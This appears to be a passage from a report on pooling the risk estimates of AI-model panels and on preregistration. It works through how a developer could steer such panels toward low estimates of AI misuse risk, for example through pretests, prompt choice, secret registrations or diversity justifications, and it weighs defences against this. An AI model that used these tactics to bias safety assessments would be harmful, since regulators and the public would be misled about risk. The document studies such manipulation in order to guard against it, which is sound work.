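A panel could learn its weights from ordinary forecasting questions instead, but a model that judges elections well may be poor at judging the misuse of AI. The sponsor could also try several defensible training sets and keep the one whose weights favour the members that give low estimates. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) reports the prevailing view that simple averages usually beat more complex models when training data are scarce, as they tend to be with human experts. For a panel on rare harms, a rule with nothing to fit is the better choice, even though learned weights might be more accurate elsewhere.

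Another option is to have a language model read the members' answers and reasoning and write a final figure. Alur and colleagues found that a model doing this without further research gave too much weight to outlying opinions and scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean. A version that could search for facts to resolve disagreements did better, at 0.1125. With either version, readers can no longer check the last step with a calculator. The sponsor must also choose another model and prompt, and that model's answer may change from run to run.

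### What to publish with the pooled estimate

The panel should publish every member's answer, labelled by model and prompt, alongside the pooled estimate. Readers can then apply any pooling rule they prefer, so the sponsor gains much less by choosing a favourable rule. They can also see how much the members disagreed, since a median of 1% can come from five answers close to 1% or from answers ranging from 0.01% to 20%.

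The list should include members that gave no usable answer. Douven found that one Gemini model initially failed to give a readable probability on 88% of questions and that a small Llama model refused 23% of them, mostly on political topics. He recovered nearly all of these answers by asking again or changing the instructions. If the 20% assessor in the example had refused and the sponsor had left it out, the median would have fallen from 1% to 0.55% and the arithmetic mean from 5.2% to 1.5%. The pooling rule therefore has to specify how to treat missing answers. It also has to specify whether to pool before or after multiplying when the estimate is a product of several steps.

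For a large panel, the standard deviation of the log-odds or the range of the middle half of the answers summarizes the spread better than the lowest and highest answers do. The lowest and highest answers move apart as the panel grows, even though the pooled estimate becomes more precise. In the developer's example, five independent answers would typically range from 2.0% to 12%, and 20 from 1.2% to 19%. None of these ranges includes the error that all the members share.

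Publishing only a range, with no headline figure, would better reflect a panel as divided as the one in the example and avoid giving 1% a precision it does not have. But a range of 0.01% to 20% lets a developer quote one end and a campaign group the other, so selective reporting would return after publication. A range also cannot settle whether the estimate meets a regulator's limit if the limit falls within it. A single figure can, but the result may depend on the pooling rule. If the limit is 2%, the median of 1% passes, the arithmetic mean of 5.2% fails and the trimmed mean of 2.03% just fails.

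A limit of this kind therefore needs a single figure from a rule chosen beforehand, and the choice of rule should depend on what the limit is for. The arithmetic mean is safer if the regulator mainly fears that a developer will push the estimate down, or wants a minority's warning to count. The median is better if the main concern is stray errors or inflated answers. Either can be the headline figure if the other is reported next to it. When the two differ fivefold, as they do here, the panel's disagreement is itself a finding, and a regulator would have reason to prompt the model that gave 20% to explain what could go wrong before accepting either number.

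## What must be registered in advance, and does registration work?

A registration protects a panel only if it fixes the choices that could change the pooled estimate, because the sponsor can make any remaining choice after seeing some of the answers. Work with language models involves many choices, which Vaccaro (2026) lists in a position paper on experiments with AI agents. They range from the model and the wording of the prompt to redesigns after a disappointing result.

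### A checklist for the registration

The table lists what the registration of a panel should contain and what the sponsor could still do if an item were missing.

| Item | What to write down | What stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | The exact, dated version of each model | Trying several versions of "the same" model and keeping the lowest answer |
| Prompts | The full text, including background instructions and examples | Rewording the prompt after a high answer |
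| Settings | Temperature, maximum length and amount of reasoning | Adjusting the settings until the answer falls |
| Tools and search | Which tools and websites each model may use, and the date of the run | Waiting for a week of reassuring news |
| Number of runs | Runs per assessor and how to average them | Repeating an assessor until a low answer appears |
| Evidence packet | The files themselves | Adding or removing a document after a trial run |
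| Pooling rule | The formula and the order of the calculations | Switching to the rule that gives the lowest figure |
| Refusals and unreadable answers | The number of retries and what to do if they fail | Dropping a member with a high answer over a formatting fault |
| Withdrawn models | A named substitute, or a rule that selects one | Choosing the substitute for its answer |
| Publication | When and where every answer will appear | Burying an unwelcome result |

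Exact versions matter because one model name can cover several products. The models Thomas and colleagues tested include five from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, all released between August 2025 and March 2026. A registration that listed only "GPT-5" would let the sponsor choose among five assessors for each prompt.

Thomas and colleagues, like Douven, got unusable answers. They asked models only to choose one of two labels, yet Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed their validity check every time. Their registered rule was to rerun an invalid answer once, drop it if it failed again, and discard a model if more than half of its answers were invalid. Dropping one label out of 100 hardly matters, but a panel member gives only one estimate, so dropping it removes that member from the panel. If the sponsor wants a low figure, a safer rule is to count a missing answer as equal to the highest answer on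 the panel, so that the sponsor gains nothing from a refusal.

Researchers can't register a choice they haven't noticed. Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* cites a study of a registered clinical trial in the Netherlands, where researchers made some decisions without considering that there were alternatives. A panel of AI assessors has an advantage because its whole procedure can run as a computer program. If the sponsor registers that program, it must at least run from start to finish without anyone having to make a decision along the way. Some gaps will remain, such as default settings that a provider can change on its own servers.

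*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports a set of language-model experiments. For one of the studies, the researchers recorded a hash of every script, a short code computed from the file's contents that in practice changes whenever the file does. Their analysis stops if a script no longer matches its hash. But the record has a common weakness. The researchers kept it in a private repository and acknowledge that nobody independent timestamped it. A hash lets a reader confirm that a file matches the recorded one, but not when the researchers wrote it or how many other versions they had. A sponsor therefore needs to deposit the program where an outsider controls the date.

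A registered plan sometimes turns out to be faulty, as the question about ransom payments did in Lorenz and Fritz's study. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2021), in *Pre-registration is a Game Changer*, argue that changing a plan does not defeat the purpose of registering it, which is to let readers tell planned analyses from unplanned ones. They advise researchers to declare the change, explain it and still report the result of the original plan. A panel that corrects an ambiguous question would then publish an estimate for each version, so readers could see whether the correction helped the sponsor.

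### Why ordinary registration is weak here

Simmons and colleagues see no problem with researchers running unreported pilot studies before they register. This is reasonable for experiments on people, because the registered study will recruit new participants, and a striking result that a pilot got by luck is unlikely to recur. Simmons and colleagues describe registration as a way to ensure that anyone who runs the same study again will get the same result, within sampling error.

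A sponsor using a language model can use this repeatability by running a *pretest*, a trial of candidate assessors before registration. In the invented example, rerunning the lowest of the 20 assessors gives about 1.8% on average, so registering that assessor after a pretest achieves very little.

*Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), an early argument for registration in language technology, addresses a similar difficulty. It urges caution about conclusions from existing data and suggests checking them on a newly collected test set. A sponsor with one question about one harm has no new test set to collect, but it can wait for a model that nobody outside its developer has been able to run.

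### Registering for the next model

Thomas and colleagues turned this idea into a protocol. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers it along with criteria for which future models are eligible. When the first eligible model comes out, the researcher runs the registered procedure on it and reports the result.

The eligibility criteria have to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming model families and setting limits on price, benchmark scores and the share of invalid answers. They also recommend a rule for models from new families. Without one, the researcher could decide whether such a model was eligible after seeing its answers.

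They tested the protocol on two tasks in which they knew there was no effect to find. In one, models labelled 100 scientific peer reviews as written by a human or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before capable chatbots were widely available, so presumably none were written by AI. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change the diary keepers' diets, and the second day had fewer calories in about half of the pairs.

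Thomas and colleagues ran 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in 11 configurations. Some configurations included examples or hints that favoured one label. Others kept a plain prompt but raised the temperature to 2 or presented ten items at a time. The team counted a result as distorted if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. For each distorted result, they checked whether the same configuration distorted the result on the next model released.

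In the review task, 17 of 23 distortions (74%) failed to carry over, as did 32 of 44 (73%) in the diary task. The margins of error are wide, from 54% to 88% for the reviews and from 58% to 84% for the diaries.

Most of these tests used models that already existed. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the next eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven distortions that had appeared on the model before it, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, did not appear on Grok 4.20.

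Thomas and colleagues disclose that GPT 5.4 was not on the registered list of pilot models, because it had come out shortly before the registration. Counting from the previous model, GPT 5.3, would have given five out of five, so adding GPT 5.4 late did not make the result look better.

A researcher who expects to face the protocol could choose a configuration whose distortion is likely to carry over. Thomas and colleagues simulated two such strategies: registering the configuration with the largest distortion on the latest model, and registering the one that had distorted results on the most models so far. At least 60% of distortions still failed to carry over. Within each provider's models, at least 50% failed to, though some of these comparisons involved very few cases.

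They also checked that the protocol did not suppress real effects. They resampled the diary pairs so that the second day was lower in 55% to 95% of them, then measured how often the next model confirmed an effect that the previous one had found. The next model confirmed the effect about as often as a second measurement with the same model did.

Thomas and colleagues argue that using the newest model does not remove the need for registration. They report that four of the six models released after their registration still gave a distorted result in at least one configuration. Without registration, a researcher could try different configurations until one gave such a result, and report only that one.

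### How much of the effect is chance?

Both thresholds are low. A model choosing at random in each of the 100 diary pairs would have about a 31% chance of choosing the second day at least 53 times. Thomas and colleagues calculate that a conventional significance test would require 59%. Only two of the 184 valid diary results reached that level, and neither of the configurations that produced them reached it on the next model.

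Many of the distortions may therefore have been chance results, which would tend to disappear when measured again (*regression to the mean*). Thomas and colleagues' published results allow a simple check. If a distortion on one model reflects a lasting property of the configuration, that configuration should cross the threshold on the next model more often than the average configuration does.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
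|---|---|---|
| Valid results | 197 | 184 |
| Results over the threshold | 23 (12%) | 44 (24%) |
| Of these, also over it on the next model | 6 (26%) | 12 (27%) |

In the diary task, a configuration that had just distorted a result did so again 27% of the time, almost the same as the 24% rate for all results. In the registered diary test, one of the six configurations that had distorted GPT 5.4's result also distorted Grok 4.20's, as did two of the five that had not.

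The headline figure of 73% is weak evidence that the protocol can stop strong, lasting distortions, because the diary task contained few of them. But the protocol is supposed to make a search on old models useless for predicting the new one, and in the diary task the search was close to useless.

The review task shows more sign of a lasting effect, since 26% is about twice the general rate. Several Anthropic models labelled too many reviews as AI-written when given ten at once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 11% to 13% of reviews this way, and the two Claude Opus models before it labelled 2% to 6%. If only Anthropic models had been eligible, four of eight distortions would have carried over. So a sponsor that registers only one provider's models may keep some of its advantage, although readers would see the restriction in the registration.

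Nobody seems to have tested the protocol on probability estimates, but the invented example gives an idea of what to expect. Switching to a new model changes the model effect and the random draw, but not the prompt effect. A developer that registers whichever of its four prompts gives the lowest average on current models can expect an estimate of about 3.4% from the next model. That is below the centre of 5%, but well above the 1.2% to 1.8% it could get by choosing freely among the 20 answers. The calculation assumes that a prompt shifts every model's answer by the same amount. If prompts affect models differently, the developer keeps less of its advantage.

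### When the whole panel must be new

For a single model, the delay is short. Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of about ten days, and a mean of 14.5 days, for the next eligible model.

A panel takes longer to assemble. After Thomas and colleagues registered their experiment, it took 55 days for all four providers to release an eligible model. The last was Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which failed the validity check in every configuration of the diary task, so assembling a panel for that task would have taken even longer. A panel of the next five releases from any provider would also have taken 55 days, and two of the five would have come from xAI.

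A developer could register early to avoid delaying its product, but it would then have to fix the evidence packet before it had its system's final test results. It would also see the first members' answers weeks before the last member existed. Seeing them early does no harm if the developer has to finish the exercise and publish it, but otherwise it could abandon the panel when the first answers were unfavorable.

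Waiting for a panel makes it less likely that a developer will get a low estimate by luck. Suppose again that the developer has registered the prompt that produces the lowest answers and needs an estimate below a regulator's limit of 2%. It has about a 22% chance of getting one with one new model, but only about a 4% chance if it averages the log-odds from five new models. The expected figure is 3.4% in both cases, but the average of five answers is much less likely to fall far below it.

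Mixing old and new models saves time but can undo the protection. If three of five members are existing models that gave less than 2% in a pretest and do so again, the median will be below 2% whatever estimates the two new members give. To prevent this, new models have to be in the majority.

The protocol also assumes that the sponsor cannot run a model before its release. This is fair for a university researcher, but an AI developer can test its own models for weeks or months before releasing them. If the sponsor is a developer, the registration should exclude that developer's models.

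### Secret registrations

The sponsor could also register many procedures privately, run them all when the new model appears and reveal only the registration with the best result. That registration would still have a genuine date. Suppose the sponsor writes 20 defensible prompts and registers each one separately for the next model. With the variances from the invented example, the lowest answer would be about 1.7%. If each prompt were run on a panel of five new models instead, the lowest pooled answer would be about 2.2%.

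Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this objection but reply that it applies to all preregistration and that registries have defences. They rely on Simmons and colleagues, who describe two registries. AsPredicted is a website where researchers answer a few questions about a planned study and receive a dated document. Its software flags a submission that resembles a recent one, and the researcher must then combine the two or delete the earlier one. The Open Science Framework (OSF) eventually makes every registration public, so a suspicious reader can look for others. After roughly 40,000 submissions to AsPredicted, Simmons and colleagues knew of no attempt at this kind of deception, although they had looked for it in the early years.

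That record is somewhat reassuring about ordinary research, where a second registration is of little use without a second study, and recruiting participants for 20 studies would be expensive. It is less reassuring about AI panels, because running 20 prompts costs almost nothing. Some cases may also have gone undetected.

The defences have gaps as well. AsPredicted has no searchable directory of all its registrations, according to ZBW's *AsPredicted*, a guide from a German economics library. OSF allows an embargo of up to four years, as guidance from Charles University in Prague notes. With an embargo that long, an estimate of the risk over the next 12 months would be long out of date before a reader could search for the plans whose results went unreported. A sponsor could also split the plans between both registries, or have different employees file them.

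The sponsor also doesn't need to file everything at once. If one new model gives too high a figure, the sponsor can register again for the next model. With a 22% chance of success each time, it would need four or five attempts on average to get below the 2% limit. If new models came out as often as those in Thomas and colleagues' study, that would take about ten weeks.

Thomas and colleagues suggest a public registry of all preregistered analyses that use language models. For risk estimates, a regulator could go further and accept only panels registered with it, with each registration public from the first day. It could also require each report to list the sponsor's earlier registrations on the same question. A sponsor could still run other panels in private, but it could not later present one of them as the registered panel.

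### What registration has achieved in medicine

Preregistration has its longest record in clinical trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, while all 25 published later had been. Of the unregistered trials, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the registered trials.

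Kaplan and Irvin also found that in 12 of the 25 registered trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the trials' researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, they could have claimed success in nearly half of the trials. Choosing an outcome this way closely resembles a sponsor choosing among assessors.

Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that the comparison cannot show that registration caused the whole decline, because the sample was small and much else changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute became more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out one explanation, that later trials compared drugs with tougher alternatives, because 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.

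Registering a trial does not guarantee that anyone will see its result. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* reports that, for the years before 2007, between 8.7% and 24.5% of completed trials had results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry. The share reached 36% for 2007, when the registry opened a results database. Some of the missing results may have appeared in journals, but a reader who relied on the registry would not have found results for most completed trials.

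Published reports often depart from the registered plan too. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in 2015. They compared each report with the plan made before the trial began, and counted openly declared changes as correct. They found discrepancies in 58 trials (87%). The reports correctly presented 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they included 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new.

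Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Two of the five journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, published none, although all five officially endorsed the reporting standard that the letters cited. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours, which helps to explain why so few readers do it.

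A well-designed panel would be far easier to check. If the sponsor publishes every answer, a reader can apply the registered pooling rule in seconds and see whether the result matches, but someone still has to do this. Collins, in *the preregistration halo*, describes a paper on making research more replicable whose authors claimed to have preregistered all their analyses. The registration did not mention the analysis on which the paper's title depended, and the reviewers had apparently not noticed.

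### Registration and detailed plans in social science

The best evidence on how detailed a registration has to be comes from economics. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles that reported randomised trials and appeared in 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021. If researchers keep adjusting an analysis until the result is significant, results should pile up just past the threshold for significance.

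Brodeur and colleagues found that registration alone made no clear difference to the share of near-threshold results that were just significant. Among registered trials, however, that share was about 10 percentage points lower for those with a full analysis plan. They also estimated that significant results were 1.38 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones in registered trials with a plan, and 2.09 times as likely in those without.

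Careful researchers may be more likely to write detailed plans, so the plans may not account for the whole difference. The finding about registration alone is also weakened by how Brodeur and colleagues defined preregistration. They counted any trial registered before it ended, so some researchers could have looked at early data first. Only 29 articles met the stricter test of registration before the trial began.

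In the published version, *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024), Brodeur and colleagues conclude that registrations often contain no plan, or too little detail to constrain what researchers do once they have the data. Simmons and colleagues agree that vague registrations are common but still prefer them to none, since they leave researchers somewhat less freedom and let readers see what was left vague. This helps a panel little, because a registration that fixed everything except the prompts would still let the developer in the invented example choose among four answers from each model.

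Rules requiring registration have not always had much effect. From January 2018, the American Economic Association's journals required a registry number for every field experiment submitted. In Brodeur and colleagues' sample, only 35% of the test results in those journals came from preregistered trials. The requirement did not cover every kind of trial, and researchers could meet it by registering late.

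Maziarz reviews the wider evidence and finds that it is mixed and that the benefits depend on how strict the plan is and whether researchers follow it. In one study Maziarz cites, reports of about half of the preregistered psychology experiments omitted at least one planned hypothesis.

Maziarz's main argument is that researchers can still steer a result when they register a complete plan and follow it exactly. Results often depend on small design decisions, so researchers can register whichever defensible design is likely to produce the finding they want. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking" and is mainly concerned with scientists who need novel results to get published. A developer that knows which models tend to give low estimates of AI risk can do something similar by registering a panel of those models. The pooled estimate will probably be low even if the developer follows the plan exactly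 and publishes every answer.

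## Does a fixed panel end the shopping or move it to the choice of members?

The argument that a fixed panel ends shopping has three premises: a sponsor can shop only by choosing among answers after seeing them, registration forces it to make every choice before the panel answers, and pooling limits how far any one member can move the result. If all three are true, the sponsor has nothing left to select, and its wishes cannot affect the pooled estimate.

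The objection, which applies Maziarz's idea of pre-hacking to panels, is that a sponsor can also shop for a result before the panel answers, if it can predict the answers. An assessor may have a *lean*, a lasting tendency to give higher or lower answers than other assessors on a certain kind of question. A sponsor that knows the leans can choose members likely to give the result it wants.

Pooling only partly protects against this, because it limits the influence of any one member but the sponsor chooses them all. Suppose the developer in the invented example gives one of five seats to whichever of its 20 assessors gives the lowest estimate, and fills the other four at random from the rest. If the assessors repeat their answers and the developer averages the log-odds, it can expect an estimate of about 4.0%, not far below the 5% it would get without shopping. If it gives the seats to the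 five lowest assessors instead, it can expect about 2.0%, because all five members then lower the estimate.

So the dispute is mostly about how well a sponsor can predict the answers, and how freely it can act on the prediction.

### What a pretest on the real question is worth

The sponsor can best predict the assessors' answers by pretesting them on the real question. Suppose the developer runs all 20 assessors privately, registers the five that give the lowest answers, and later publishes their median. If the answers follow a bell curve in log-odds, centred on 5% with a standard deviation of 0.8, the five lowest lie on average 1.87, 1.41, 1.13, 0.92 and 0.75 standard deviations below the centre. Those correspond to answers of about 1.2%, 1.7%, 2.1%, 2.5% and 2.8%.

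If every assessor repeats its answer in the registered run, the panel's median is 2.1%. The developer would have got 1.2% by publishing the lowest single answer. In log-odds, the median is 0.90 below the centre and the lowest answer is 1.49 below it, so selecting the panel distorts the result about 60% as much as publishing the lowest answer would. If a regulator's limit is 2%, the median would fall below it about 1% of the time for a panel that the developer chose blind and about 43% of the time for the selected panel.

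Real assessors do not repeat themselves exactly, and some of the five will have been low by luck. The log-odds mean makes this easy to include:

expected shift in log-odds = r × i × s

Here s is the spread of the answers (0.8), i is the average number of standard deviations by which the chosen members fell below the centre in the pretest, and r is the correlation between the pretest and final answers. For the five lowest of 20, i is 1.21. Because of regression to the mean, an assessor that was one standard deviation low in the pretest will on average be r standard deviations low in the final run.

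| What the sponsor knows before it registers the panel | r | Expected pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The final answers themselves | 1 | 2.0% |
| The average of ten runs of each assessor on the real question | 0.83 | 2.3% |
| One run of each assessor on the real question | 0.72 | 2.6% |
| Answers to a similar question, if leans are fairly strong | 0.5 | 3.1% |
| Answers to a similar question, if leans are weak | 0.2 | 4.2% |
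| Nothing | 0 | 5.0% |

The value of 0.72, calculated earlier for a single assessor, is the share of a low answer that persists in a rerun. Averaging ten pretest runs removes most of the chance variation from the pretest, which raises r to 0.83.

A sponsor that pretests each assessor once before choosing the panel can lower the pooled log-odds by 0.70, compared with 1.49 if it publishes only its lowest answer. Registration and pooling together remove about half of the distortion. The true distortion might be somewhat smaller, because the 20 assessors share five models and four prompts, which gives the sponsor less choice than 20 independent assessors would.

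A larger panel doesn't necessarily help. When the developer picks five of 20 assessors, the expected estimate (at r = 1) is 2.0%. It rises to 2.8% if the developer must seat ten of the 20, and to 3.7% if it must seat 15. But if the developer can find 100 defensible assessors and seats the 20 that give the lowest estimates, the expected estimate is 1.7%, lower than with five from 20. The developer's ability to lower the estimate depends on the share of eligible assessors it can leave out, and a reader who sees only the panel doesn't know that share.

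### Do leans last from one question to the next?

A sponsor cannot always pretest assessors on the real question. A regulator might withhold the evidence packet until the sponsor has registered its panel. The sponsor would then have to pretest the assessors on similar questions, and r would depend on how far their leans carry over to the real one.

The most direct evidence is from a test of whether models contradict themselves. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 16 models from eight providers 60 short scenarios about matters such as exams, projects and health, without stated probabilities. They asked separately for the probability of the good outcome and of the bad one. The two should add up to 100%, and the paper defines skew as their sum minus 100. Skew ranged from +16.6 points for Zhipu's small model GLM-4.7-flash to −7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was positive for 14 of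 the models and differed significantly from zero for all 16.

They then attributed 35.3% of the variation in skew to the model, 24.2% to the scenario and 3.7% to the subject area, which left 36.8% unexplained. A scenario that raises every model's skew equally doesn't help a sponsor choose between models, so the model's share should be compared with the unexplained remainder. If these shares behave like variances, a model's deviation on one scenario should correlate with its deviation on another at 35.3 / (35.3 + 36.8), or about 0.5. Averaging over ten scenarios would raise the correlation to about 0.67. In the invented example, these correlations would give estimates of 3.1% and 2.7%.

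These leans were hard to remove. In the models that Cho and Koshiyama checked, the direction of the skew stayed the same when they changed the system prompt, the temperature or the person the scenario was about. A warning that AI systems tend to be too optimistic lowered GPT-5.4's average estimate only from 49.5% to 46.0%. The skew disappeared when a scenario stated the probability, because the models repeated that number. Leans should therefore matter most where the evidence leaves the most to judgement, as it usually does with a new kind of harm.

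Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew optimism, but that interpretation is doubtful. A model that gives 60% to success and 50% to failure has a skew of +10, but it may simply tend to give high probabilities to whatever outcome the question names. Such a model would overstate a harm when asked about it. Cho and Koshiyama's results are better evidence that models' tendencies persist than that any particular model would give low risk estimates. A sponsor would have to run a few pretests to find out whether a model's risk estimates run high or low.

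Models can differ even more on yes-or-no forecasts. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compares six models' accuracy on forecasting questions about science and on altered versions of them. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which mostly answered no, was right on 17.6% of the original questions and 77.6% of the altered ones. Another model, which mostly answered yes, was right on 93.2% and 9.2%, respectively. Across both sets, all six models were right between 45% and 52% of the time, which is about chance. Someone could have chosen a model for its tendency to answer yes or no and lost almost no accuracy.

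Models' leans may be weaker on everyday forecasting questions. Schoenegger and colleagues' test of prompts found that four models' forecasts had much the same overall distribution. If that holds for risk questions too, a sponsor without access to the real question would learn little about which models to choose by testing them on similar questions.

A model's lean can also change when someone rewords the question or updates the model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested both in a preregistered study of essay marking. Twelve models graded 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and mildest models differed by 219 points on average, although all 12 correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). On English essays, the harshest and mildest models differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, whereas two trained human markers differed by about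 1%.

When Sunkavalli paraphrased the marking instructions, about 95% of pairs of models kept their order from harsh to mild in Portuguese, but only 78% did in English. Replacing a model with its successor disturbed the leans more. Severity shifted in all five such comparisons, by up to 133 points. Essay marks are not probabilities, but these results suggest that a sponsor can rely on a lean only while using the same version of the model, which is a point in favour of the next-model protocol.

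### An old problem in the theory of voting

A sponsor that can predict the answers still has to work out which panel to register. Voting theorists have studied the same task for an official who decides who may vote. In *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987) asked what such an official could achieve by adding or removing voters or candidates, and how much computation it would take.

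They assumed that the organiser knows every voter's preferences in advance and that everyone votes sincerely. They did not think this realistic, but they wanted to see whether control could be difficult even with these advantages. A sponsor of an AI panel comes much closer to having them, because a pretest reveals most of what each assessor will answer and an assessor does not vote tactically against the sponsor's plan.

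Bartholdi and colleagues found that the difficulty of choosing the voters depends on the voting rule. Under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first choices wins, it is easy. Each extra voter adds one vote to one candidate, so the organiser only has to count supporters. Under Condorcet voting, the winner must beat every other candidate in a head-to-head contest. Each added voter affects all those contests at once, and the next may strengthen the effect in some and cancel it in others. Finding the right voters is then an NP-complete problem, and no known method for solving such problems stays fast as the numbers grow.

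A panel that estimates one probability is easy to manipulate through the choice of members. The sponsor sorts the candidates by their pretest answers and takes the lowest. To get a median below a regulator's limit, it needs only enough candidates under the limit to fill a majority of the seats. A more complicated pooling rule would hardly help, because there are only 15,504 ways to choose five assessors from 20, and a computer can try them all in a moment. Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own results, since a problem of limited size can always be solved by checking every possibility.

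*Bribery and Control in Judgment Aggregation*, by Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues, extends the theory from voters to judges, whom someone can add, remove or replace. In one of its examples, the parties to an international arbitration may ask for several arbitrators in the hope of appointing one who is sympathetic to their case. In another, lawyers in American jury selection can reject a limited number of jurors without giving a reason, and some have used this right to exclude people by race.

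They also point out that control can be legitimate, as when a country excludes children from voting. A sponsor likewise has good reasons to leave out some assessors, such as a model that often fails to return a readable number. But a sponsor can give a reason like this for any exclusion, whether or not it was the real one, which makes exclusions hard for a critic to challenge.

### Choosing members for their diversity

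A sponsor that picked five assessors for their low answers would be unlikely to admit it, but could say it chose them for diversity. That would be an attractive justification because a panel whose members make different mistakes is usually more accurate. But there are several ways to measure diversity, and they lead to different panels.

In *Diverse by Reasoning*, Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested one way to choose panel members. They gave 25 models 350 questions on mathematics, science, planning and other subjects, converted each model's written reasoning into vectors, and averaged those vectors to get a signature for each model. They then sorted the signatures into three groups and formed a panel of three from the most typical model in each group.

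They sorted the models by two standard methods, k-means++, which groups models around a chosen number of centres, and hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar models step by step. They then scored both panels, along with eight other ways of using the models, on two sets of 100 forecasting questions. All the events happened after every model's training data ended.

| Method | FutureX-Past (rank of ten) | BTF-v3 (rank of ten) |
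|---|---|---|
| Typical models, K-means++ groups | 0.302 (1st) | 0.810 (joint 2nd) |
| Typical models, hierarchical groups | 0.270 (8th) | 0.830 (1st) |
| All 25 models | 0.296 (2nd) | 0.800 (joint 4th) |

On FutureX-Past, where the answers include sets and rankings as well as yes or no, the same kind of panel came first or eighth depending on the sorting method. The two methods ranked in the opposite order on BTF-v3, where the panel gives probabilities and is scored on how often they fall on the right side of 50%. A sponsor could therefore justify either panel by citing only the benchmark that favors it.

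The differences are also too small to settle which panel is better. On BTF-v3, the two panels differ by two questions out of 100. On FutureX-Past, they differ by 0.032, but the members' answers often tied, and the choice of tie-breaking rule could change the K-means++ panel's score by 0.052. Chetlapalli and colleagues broke ties alphabetically, and no rule they tried was reliably better than choosing at random.

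They also drew 1,000 random panels with one model from each K-means++ group. On each benchmark, about one in six did at least as well as the panel of typical models (171 on BTF-v3 and 167 on FutureX-Past). Choosing typical models may have some value, but a sponsor that chose another panel from the same groups would have a fair chance of matching their accuracy.

Even the number of groups was a matter of judgement. A common statistic for judging such groupings favoured two groups over three, but Chetlapalli and colleagues chose three because two-member panels would have tied on 72 of the 100 FutureX-Past questions. The choice was sensible and they explained it, but it shows that one idea of diversity can produce many defensible panels.

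Choosing the *most* different models within each group gave worse results. On FutureX-Past, a 12-member panel chosen this way scored below 947 of 1,000 random panels of the same size. But across 498 possible panels, those whose members reasoned more differently tended to score slightly better on FutureX-Past, after allowing for panel size (correlation 0.21). There was no such relationship on BTF-v3, where the panel reported a median probability, as a risk panel might. Chetlapalli and colleagues conclude that diversity is associated with stronger panels but does not yet provide a rule for choosing one.

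Other researchers define a good mixture differently. Aitchison and colleagues measured how far two models' forecasts diverged, regardless of the models' reasoning. Turkmen and colleagues propose adding models one at a time, each time choosing the one that adds the most new information about the correct answer. In their example, a panel of models from several developers answered a medical question correctly, while a panel of mostly GPT models, with higher average accuracy, got it wrong.

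A developer sponsoring the assessment could use these differences to justify including or excluding Grok. Grok 4 was the hardest member to replace in Aitchison and colleagues' best panel. In Chetlapalli and colleagues' hierarchical sorting, the later Grok 4.3 formed a group of its own, which guaranteed it a place on the panel. But their K-means++ panel consisted of Qwen 2.5, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4. The developer could cite the first two results to include Grok if it gave a low estimate of the developer's risk, or cite the K-means++ panel to leave it out if the estimate was high.

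Having to give a reason for the choice of panel still restrains a sponsor. Suppose the developer may register a panel of five only if a published criterion selects it, and four criteria are available, all unrelated to the answers. The log-odds means of such panels would vary around the centre of the 20 assessors with a standard deviation of about 0.31. The lowest of the four would be 1.03 × 0.31 = 0.32 below the centre on average, which gives an estimate of 3.7%. With ten criteria, the estimate would be about 3.2%. With four, the developer could achieve about a third of the distortion it could get by choosing the five lowest assessors outright. Each new criterion weakens the restraint, and a sponsor that can invent its own criteria is restrained very little.

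### Replies to the objection

Pretests cost little money, which weakens the defense of fixed panels that many sponsors won't bother with the expense and effort. Chetlapalli and colleagues paid $21.26 to put 100 BTF-v3 questions to all 25 models, or about 21 cents a question. At that rate, ten pretest runs of every model on one question would cost around two dollars. A long evidence packet might make each run a hundred times as expensive, but the total would still be only about $200, which is trivial for a company with a product to release.

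Cost might deter a sponsor from pretesting hundreds of assessors, but most of the benefit comes from the first few. The sponsor may not need a pretest if someone has published which way the models lean, as Cho and Koshiyama have for one kind of question. An employee who uses several models every day may know roughly which ones are alarmist, and could leave those out without thinking of it as shopping.

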